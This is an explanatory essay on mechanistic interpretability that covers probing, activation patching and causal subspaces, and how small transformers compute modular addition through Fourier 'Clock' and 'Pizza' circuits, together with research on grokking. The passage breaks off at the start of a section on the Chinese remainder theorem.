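# How neural networks represent numbers and arithmetic, and how far the findings reach toward mathematical proof

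## What it takes to show that a network uses an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their answers. A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. Training on examples sets its coefficients, called weights. Engineers design the training but not the method the network learns, and for most tasks nobody knows what that method is.

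Researchers have analyzed small networks that add numbers and found a procedure based on sines and cosines, not the carrying taught at school. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that they understood this procedure only in retrospect. Researchers have since found related codes for numbers in large language models. It is much less clear whether this kind of analysis can extend to mathematical proof, where a model handles hypotheses and goals as well as integers.

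The statement that a network uses an algorithm combines three claims that need different experiments. The first is that an observer can read some quantity in the algorithm, such as the sum of two numbers, from the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). The second is that those activations control the answer. The third, and most demanding, is that the components found so far account for the whole behaviour, so that they would still produce it with the rest of the network removed. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Researchers can easily make this mistake by reporting an algorithm when they have shown only the first claim.

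### From tokens to an answer

The networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, so the prompt 6+8= becomes "6", "+", "8" and "=". An embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

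Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between positions and consists of several heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies it by its own matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The network produces the answer to 6+8= at the position of "=", so attention has to bring information about the 6 and the 8 there.

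The MLP transforms each position's vector separately, using many units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a non-linear function (the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero), multiplies a fixed output vector by the result, and adds the product to the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each neuron instead takes two weighted sums, applies the non-linear function to one, and multiplies the two together. This lets the network combine two numbers directly.

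After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits; a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. In a network with a single layer the whole computation at the last position is short enough to write out, roughly in the notation of *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024):

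$$x^{(1)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_j \mathrm{head}_j, \qquad x^{(2)} = x^{(1)} + W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x^{(1)}), \qquad \mathrm{logits} = W_U\,x^{(2)}$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding of the last token, the $W$s are weight matrices, and $\mathrm{head}_j$ is what attention head $j$ adds.

Because each head and neuron adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can split the logit for "14" into direct contributions from each of them. Real models rescale the stream before each part, which complicates this a little. The residual stream also has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent the first addend, which may instead lie along a direction that mixes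 hundreds of coordinates.

### Arithmetic on a clock

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a chosen number $n$, called the modulus. A 12-hour clock uses modulus 12. Five hours after ten o'clock it is three o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3, written $(10+5) \bmod 12 = 3$. The last digit of an ordinary sum is the sum modulo 10.

Numbers can also be encoded as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number $a$ goes at the angle $2\pi a/T$, where the period $T$ is the number of steps in a full turn, and is stored as the cosine and sine of that angle. A pair of directions that encodes those two values is called a Fourier feature. With $T = 10$, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 land on the same point, so the feature encodes a number's last digit but not its size.

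The standard small experiment, used in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), gives a one-layer transformer the tokens $a$, $b$ and "=", and computes the training loss only on its output at the "=".

### Reading a quantity from the activations

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Its prediction is $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on some prompts and test them on others. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recover Fourier features of a sum. For the prompt 8+5= and period 10, the targets are the sine and cosine of $2\pi \cdot 13/10$.

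A linear probe that fits well shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the network computed it or that later computation depends on it. Suppose one direction of the residual stream holds $a$ and another holds $b$. A probe can add the two and recover $a+b$ perfectly, even if no component of the network has added them. The last digit of the sum is a better target, because no function of $a$ alone plus a function of $b$ alone can produce it. (If two such functions add up to 0 for 0+0 and to 5 for both 5+0 and 0+5, they must add up to 10 for 5+5, where the last digit is 0.) A linear probe that recovers the last digit is therefore some evidence that the network has combined the two numbers. Later layers may still not use the result, and on some arithmetic tasks the results of probes and causal tests do conflict.

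The probe may also learn the task by itself. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common control, which is to randomise the labels and see how well a probe does with them.

A failed linear probe is also limited evidence, because the activations may contain the answer in a form the probe can't read. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where $a$ divided by $b$ means the number that gives $a$ when multiplied by $b$. (Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, since 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.) They replaced the usual linear unembedding with a small MLP. The MLP answered about 95% of the validation problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations managed about 20%. In the runs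 where the embeddings happened to form Fourier circles, the linear probe succeeded as well.

An ordinary transformer has a linear unembedding, so its final answer must be linearly readable at the last layer. Saurez and colleagues think such linear interfaces explain why probes work as often as they do. However, an intermediate quantity that only an MLP uses need not be linearly readable.

### Changing the activations

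To test whether part of a network controls its output, a researcher has to interfere with the network as it runs. Ablation, the crudest method, replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and measures the change in accuracy. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. For example, a researcher can save an activation while the model runs on 6+8= and insert it during a run on 3+4=. If the output changes from 7 to 14, that activation carries something the answer depends on.

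The direction of a patch determines what it tests. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), moving activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether the original activations are necessary for it. In the paper's toy example, an attention head carries "Nobel" forward to a neuron, which combines it with "Peace". Corrupting parts of the working run shows that the word embeddings, the head and the neuron all matter. Restoring parts of the corrupted run identifies only the neuron, because each of the other parts supplies only half of the input the neuron requires.

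Both techniques can give misleading results. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing a component may push the network into states it never normally enters. They also warn that later components sometimes compensate for the damage, which makes an important component look unnecessary.

Patching a whole vector is also coarse, since the state at "=" holds both addends and much else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method uses training to search for a causal subspace, which is a small set of directions in the residual stream where swapping the contents swaps the model's answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

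Let the columns of a matrix $R$ be those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Let $h$ be the state on the original prompt and $h_c$ the state on a second, counterfactual prompt. The swap is

$$h' = h + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h)$$

The intervention shifts the original state by the difference between the two states along the chosen directions. Everything at right angles to those directions stays the same.

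An imaginary residual stream has three coordinates, which hold the first addend, the second addend and something unrelated. On 6+8= the state is $h = (6, 8, 1)$, and on 3+4= it is $h_c = (3, 4, 5)$. Under the hypothesis that the first coordinate carries the first addend, $R$ is the single column $(1, 0, 0)$. Then $R^\top h = 6$, $R^\top h_c = 3$, and $h' = (3, 8, 1)$. If the rest of the network adds the two addends, it should now output 11. Neither prompt has 11 as its answer, so the network can't produce it by copying the answer to either prompt.

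In a real network, nobody knows $R$ beforehand, so distributed alignment search learns it. The method starts from some $R$, performs swaps on many pairs of prompts, and compares each output with the answer the hypothesis predicts. It then adjusts $R$ by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on new pairs after which the network gives the predicted answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the hypothesised algorithm.

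Swapping single neurons between runs can miss a variable that a network does encode, as Geiger and colleagues show with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1, but first rotates them by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden units holds a mixture of both inputs. It then adds the two units, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. If the first hidden unit stood for the first input, then copying its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output to "true". The result is instead −0.26, which means "false". When the rotation is undone before swapping, every swap gives the correct output.

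A high score doesn't prove that a subspace represents the sum. A subspace that holds both addends would also pass, because swapping both addends changes the sum in exactly the predicted way. Geiger and colleagues found a similar case in a language model that judged whether one word entails another ("dog" entails "mammal"). They reached 100% accuracy when swapping the supposed entailment relation, but then found that the subspace decomposed into representations of the two words. For addition, researchers can check for this by trying to swap one addend on its own.

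*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a worse problem, in which a swap changes the answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the first of two coordinates differs between prompts but later layers don't use it, while they do use the second, which is always 0. The states are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. If we swap along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula gives $h' = (0, -1)$. The second coordinate has changed, which may well flip the output. The experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the diagonal represents a variable used in the unpatched computation.

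### Accounting for the whole behaviour

A circuit is a set of network components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. To claim that a circuit is complete, researchers must remove everything else and check whether the behaviour remains.

Feucht and colleagues ran both halves of this test on ordinary addition in Llama-3.1-8B. They first found a causal subspace for the sum, then picked out the neurons in the layer 18 MLP whose output vectors point strongly into that subspace. There were 28, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. Zeroing those 28 cut accuracy from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the MLP instead left accuracy at 86%.

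This is a strong result, but the other layers stayed intact, so the 86% applies only to the step that combines two numbers earlier layers had already supplied. The missing nine points came mostly from prompts where both addends were large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

Even a complete circuit only identifies the parts involved, and someone still has to explain what they compute. One demanding test of an explanation is to use it to build a replacement for those parts by hand, then put the replacement into the network. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers did this for curve detectors in an image model.

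### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Unlike a probe or a swap, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose a quantity to look for. It is an auxiliary network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation $z$, it computes feature strengths $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} z + b)$ and a reconstruction $\hat z = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f$ (leaving out some constants), and training minimises $\lVert z - \hat z\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$. The second term penalises having many features active at once. The dictionary has more entries than $z$ has dimensions, on the theory that networks store more features than they have dimensions. The reconstructions lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which a dictionary of 16 million features, inserted into GPT-4, degraded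 its predictions to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They add that treating features as a list of single directions leaves their geometry unexplained. This is a problem for numbers represented on a circle, which needs at least two directions.

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour: $h' = h + \alpha u$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $u$ can come from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, subtracting a sentiment direction turns generated text from positive to negative. Steering is causal evidence, but a large enough $\alpha$ may produce the output through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use. When Feucht and colleagues used their probes to steer the model toward a different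 sum, they had to scale the Fourier features up by a factor of ten, which they took as a hint that those features alone may not fully override the later computation.

### Why arithmetic became the test case

Nearly everything above depends on knowing what the network should output after an intervention. For addition, the correct output is always known, even when an input changes. If a 3 replaces the 6 in 6 + 8, the sum must be 11. There are also few enough inputs to plot a neuron's activation for every one, with 10,000 prompts if both addends run from 1 to 100 and 9,409 pairs modulo 97. Candidate algorithms fit in a few lines of mathematics, and rival candidates imply different activations. A step in a mathematical proof only partly meets these conditions.

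Interpretability researchers have come to use the small transformer that does modular addition much as biologists use the fruit fly, as a simple system for studying more general questions. Sharkey and colleagues, who compare such networks to biology's model organisms, warn that researchers who concentrate on toy networks, or on narrow subtasks of larger ones, may develop methods that fail to generalise to the settings where understanding a model matters most.

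## How a small transformer adds by rotation

Most research on how neural networks do arithmetic builds on the analysis of one small model in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained the model to compute $(a+b) \bmod 113$, then worked out its method from its weights. The model is a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

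They named the algorithm Fourier multiplication. It is now more commonly called the Clock, the name Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave it in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

### The algorithm

The Clock places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the modulus. Counting from 0 to $p$ goes around this circle $k$ times, so this is a Fourier feature with period $p/k$. The embedding matrix turns the token $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies, and does the same for $b$.

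To add the numbers, the network has to add their angles. Adding the two vectors doesn't do this (the sum of two points on a circle usually isn't even on the circle). The angle-addition identities from trigonometry do, but they require products of coordinates. If $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$ are the two angles, then

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$
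$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

Attention and the MLP compute the two coordinates of the point at angle $w_k(a+b)$ on a circle. If the angles add up to more than a full turn, the point is the same as the one for the remainder, so the network needs no separate step for the modulus.

The output matrices then compare this point with every candidate answer $c$, using a third identity:

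$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

The values $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants in the weights, so for any given $c$ this is just a weighted sum of two values from the previous step. The logit for $c$ adds up the results over the frequencies that the network uses, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies:

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

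At the correct answer every cosine equals 1, whatever its frequency.

### Nine plus seven, modulo 13

Take $9 + 7 = 16$, which leaves a remainder of 3 modulo 13. With $k = 1$, each step of one is a turn of 360/13 ≈ 27.7 degrees. So 9 sits at 249.2 degrees, with coordinates (−0.355, −0.935), and 7 sits at 193.8 degrees, with coordinates (−0.971, −0.239). The identities give

$$\cos(w_1 \cdot 16) = (-0.355)(-0.971) - (-0.935)(-0.239) \approx 0.121$$
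$$\sin(w_1 \cdot 16) = (-0.935)(-0.971) + (-0.355)(-0.239) \approx 0.993$$

This is the point for the number 3, at 83.1 degrees. Comparing it with the candidates gives a score of 1 for $c = 3$. The neighbours 2 and 4 are each one step away and score $\cos(27.7°) \approx 0.885$, so the right answer leads by only about 0.115.

A second circle with $k = 5$ helps a great deal because each step of one is a turn of 138.5 degrees, which puts 2 and 4 far from 3.

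| Candidate answers | Score from $k=1$ | Score from $k=5$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 2, 4 | 0.885 | −0.749 | 0.137 |
| 1, 5 | 0.568 | 0.121 | 0.689 |
| 0, 6 | 0.121 | 0.568 | 0.689 |
| 7, 12 | −0.355 | −0.971 | −1.326 |
| 8, 11 | −0.749 | 0.885 | 0.137 |
| 9, 10 | −0.971 | −0.355 | −1.326 |

The correct answer now leads by about 1.31, and a larger lead gives it a higher probability. For a lead of 10, a network with only $k = 1$ would have to multiply its cosines by about 87, while a network with both frequencies needs a factor of only 7.6. Larger factors require larger weights, and training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

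The problem is worse with modulus 113. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the 113 numbers on the same evenly spaced points, in a different order. So the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998, about 0.0015 below the correct answer. Which wrong answer comes that close depends on the frequency. With $k = 14$, it is an answer off by 8, but with $k = 35$ that answer scores −0.990. Answers off by 16 score well on both circles (0.994 and 0.962) but score −0.65 with $k = 52$. The trained network uses these three frequencies, plus 41 and 42.

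McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that when frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed to give the correct answer a reasonable lead over the others is at most proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate. They occasionally found networks that used a single frequency, but only at the edge of the training settings they tried.

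### Where the multiplication happens

Every step of the Clock is linear except for the products. An attention head can form products because it multiplies a vector by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the "=" position pays almost no attention to itself, so the weights on $a$ and $b$ add up to 1. The weight on $a$ is close to

$$0.5 + g(a) - g(b), \qquad g(n) = \alpha\cos(w_k n) + \beta\sin(w_k n)$$

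for one frequency per head. This formula explains about 98% to 99% of the variation in each head. The head multiplies this weight by a vector that contains $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, does the same for $b$ with the remaining weight, and adds the results. The sum contains terms such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$.

Only two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and write nearly the same vectors, so the variation in their attention cancels and together they only copy the embeddings to the "=" position. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embeddings small, and that the network in effect uses these two heads to make them larger.

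So the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 have to come from the MLP, whose neurons can't multiply two inputs directly but can do something similar. Squaring the sum of two inputs gives a term with their product, since $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$. ReLU isn't a square, but it equals $(x + |x|)/2$, and $|x|$ is symmetric and bowl-like, much as $x^2$ is. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested whether this symmetric part of ReLU is what matters. They trained a two-layer network with ReLU on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. With $|x|$ or $x^2$, the network still answered every problem correctly. With $x$ or $x^3$, which have no symmetric part, accuracy fell to about 4%.

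In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. They explained this step for transformers with fixed, uniform attention, which Zhong and colleagues had concluded use a rival algorithm, the Pizza. In these models, the neurons for one frequency have phases (starting angles) spread roughly evenly around the circle. Each neuron contributes something like one rectangle in a numerical estimate of an integral whose exact value is proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Nanda and colleagues' network has trainable attention, so this explanation doesn't directly cover it.

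### Four lines of evidence

The first line of evidence, which is only suggestive, is that the network is periodic throughout. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a table of values as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had a non-negligible size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The attention patterns, neurons and logits are also periodic in the inputs.

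The second line of evidence comes from the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the algorithm is right, this matrix needs only ten quantities from the MLP, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The matrix has approximately rank 10, meaning that its output depends almost entirely on ten directions in the space of neuron activations. Rebuilding it from those ten waves gives an error of less than 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues then measured what the MLP writes along each direction. In the direction that should hold $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$, the product of the two cosines had a coefficient of 44.6 and the product of the two sines had one of −43.6, close to the equal and opposite values that the identity requires. Across the ten directions, the predicted wave explains between 93% and 98% of the variance.

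The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of at most two sines and cosines, all at one frequency, explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The output weights of these neurons contain the same frequency and essentially no other. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the logits only through waves of that frequency.

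The fourth line of evidence is a set of ablations, which test whether the network depends only on these waves. The loss below is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer, so lower is better. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
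| Keep only the $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ parts of the neurons | 0.000000055 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 0.000000072 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The network does worse than random guessing without the ten directions, but its loss halves when everything else is removed from the MLP's output. This analysis comes much closer to explaining the network's whole behaviour than most circuit analyses do, although 79 neurons don't fit the formulas well and the sum of cosines leaves about 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained.

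Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used the same algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run. Networks with two layers or other prime moduli gave similar results, though the fit was sometimes worse. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the sum of cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits.

### Grokking and the progress measures

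The network memorises the training pairs before it learns this algorithm. It quickly reaches 100% accuracy on those pairs, but its test accuracy stays low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then climbs to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this late jump from memorising to generalising in 2022, and called it grokking.

From the test accuracy alone, one might think that the network stumbled on the algorithm at around epoch 10,000. Because Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished circuit looked like, they could search for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden jump in performance:

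- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies from the logits. It is low if the Fourier circuit can do the task on its own.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can do without the circuit, because it has memorised the answers.

Until epoch 1,400, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses stay almost flat, but the excluded loss rises, which means the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies for pairs it had already memorised. The restricted loss starts to fall in the same period. The test loss drops suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the sum of squared weights also falls sharply.

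The circuit forms well before test accuracy jumps. Until the jump, what is left of the memorised solution interferes with the circuit's answers on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues call the last phase cleanup because the network is losing the memorised solution rather than learning to add.

They attribute this to weight decay. Memorising more pairs takes larger weights, whereas the Clock needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are. With enough training pairs, the Clock can therefore reach a given loss with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The explanation fits the results for different amounts of data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised straight away, those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 10% or 20% still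 hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. With modulus 53 there are only 2,809 pairs in total, and the networks didn't generalise until Nanda and colleagues raised the weight decay from 1 to 5.

The progress measures explain the jump after the fact, but they don't predict when it will come. To compute them, one needs to know the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. (They also tried every frequency in turn and took the largest excluded loss, which avoids this problem but still only works for this task.)

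### What later work confirmed and corrected

The Fourier code has replicated well. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained a transformer and two MLPs on addition modulo 97. Five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy (the summed squares) in the transformer's embeddings and about 75% in the MLPs'. One of the transformer's five is frequency 0, which is a constant. The paper calls sparse Fourier codes a universal property of networks that grok this task, which seems too strong for one run per architecture. Nanda and colleagues had already found exceptions. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, the networks generalised without sparse Fourier embeddings.

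Networks can grok modular arithmetic without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues had taken weight decay or some other regularisation to be necessary, reporting that their transformers never grokked without it. But *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes a two-layer MLP that grokked on modular arithmetic with no weight decay, and its weights grew as it did so. Networks in *When Data Falls Short* (2025) did the same on addition and subtraction. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), networks without weight decay also generalised perfectly in the end, but more gradually.

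Weight decay doesn't seem necessary for the circles either. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) includes MLPs that grokked without it and still had similarly sparse Fourier weights, although the paper describes this evidence as very superficial. Even with weight decay, the order of events can differ. In the network that He and colleagues studied, the weights were still growing while the test loss fell sharply, and weight decay became dominant only later. Some of these counterexamples are MLPs, and at least one used a different loss function, so weight decay may well explain grokking in the original transformer, even though it doesn't explain grokking in general.

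None of this explains why training produces circles. He and colleagues propose an explanation for two-layer networks, describing training as a lottery among the frequencies in each neuron. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency grows faster the larger it is and the better its phase in the neuron's input weights matches its phase in the output weights, so one that starts out large and well aligned soon dwarfs the others. This would explain why different runs end up with different key frequencies. Their proofs assume small starting weights and neurons that square their inputs, and they track the weights as Fourier components from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects to presupposing Fourier components in this way, and tries instead to derive them from statistics of the training data.

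Trained networks may not use the Clock in the form that Nanda and colleagues described. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that the inputs to the first layer of neurons are close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with no product of the two, even in networks with trainable attention. If so, the MLP does nearly all of the multiplication.

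## Other circuits for modular addition, and what decides between them

The Clock multiplies coordinates, and in Nanda and colleagues' network attention computes some of those products. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with every attention weight fixed at the same value, so its attention layer could add the two vectors but not multiply their coordinates. The network still put the numbers on circles and solved the task. Zhong and colleagues worked out how it gets from the summed vectors to the answer, and named the algorithm the Pizza.

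### Averaging instead of multiplying

The Pizza starts with the same circles as the Clock, but the network then averages the two points:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on $a+b$. Its distance from the centre depends only on $a-b$. (The plain sum of the two vectors is twice as long, $2|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$.)

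With modulus 13 and $k=1$, 9 + 7 and 0 + 3 both have the answer 3. Their midpoints are at 221.5 and 41.5 degrees, on opposite sides of the centre. Every pair with the answer 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two points. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name.

To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling either 221.5 or 41.5 degrees gives 83.1 degrees (after removing full turns), which is the position of 3. Absolute values can approximate the doubling, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Trained networks use a more elaborate version with many neurons, the numerical integral that Yip and colleagues described.

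The logits of the two algorithms for one frequency differ by a single factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The factor is small when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the circle. For example, 5 + 11 is also 3 modulo 13, but 5 and 11 are 166 degrees apart. The Clock gives 3 a score of 1 for both 9 + 7 and 5 + 11, while the Pizza gives it 0.885 for 9 + 7 and 0.121 for 5 + 11. For 5 + 11, the correct answer scores 0.115 higher than its neighbours with the Clock, but only 0.014 higher with the Pizza. On a 12-hour clock face, the Pizza can fail completely. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the same midpoint corresponds to two different answers, 8 and 10.

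More circles help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. With $k=5$, the factor for 5 + 11 is 0.568. Zhong and colleagues also found that each of the network's three main circles had a companion with twice the frequency, on which numbers nearly opposite on the main circle land close together. The companions contribute little to the finished network's answers, but Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they mattered more earlier in training, before weight decay shrank them.

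### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to compare this network, which has constant attention, with one that had ordinary attention. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in the embedding of $b$. The two responses are identical if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, but if it multiplies them, the response to $a$ depends on $b$. The average similarity was 99.4% with constant attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention.

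Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by their spread over all pairs. A low value means that $a-b$ accounts for most of the variation, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

They also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The constant-attention network then got 32.8% of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. With three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% accuracy, while the ordinary network reached 100%.

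As attention varied continuously from constant to ordinary, one-layer networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. This comparison covers only networks whose embeddings formed circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that the two kinds of transformer learn different circuits. They trained 703 networks of each kind, along with as many MLPs that receive the sum of the two embeddings and as many that receive the embeddings side by side. In all of them, the two waves that reach a first-layer neuron add up to roughly $\cos(w_k a + \varphi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi)$. If the phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are equal, this is the same as

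$$2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)$$

which contains the Pizza's factor. If the phases are unrelated, different neurons are weak at different values of $a-b$, so together they can cover every pair. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found mostly equal or nearly equal phases in both kinds of transformer and in the MLPs that receive the sum. Only the MLPs with side-by-side embeddings learned unrelated phases. They also examined the very network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock, and found the Pizza's disc in the inputs to its neurons. They conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally.

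This claim seems too strong. They recomputed gradient symmetricity and report that the two kinds of transformer are very close on every measure. But their table lists a distance of 0.775 between them, labelled a very strong difference (the two kinds of MLP are 1.35 apart). The logits of the published Clock network also hardly depend on $a-b$, which is hard to explain if its neurons receive only the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find a few neurons with a product term in networks with ordinary attention, and describe attention there as a weak non-linearity. Perhaps ordinary attention moves a network only part of the way from the Pizza to the Clock.

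### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks and Pizzas are different implementations of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

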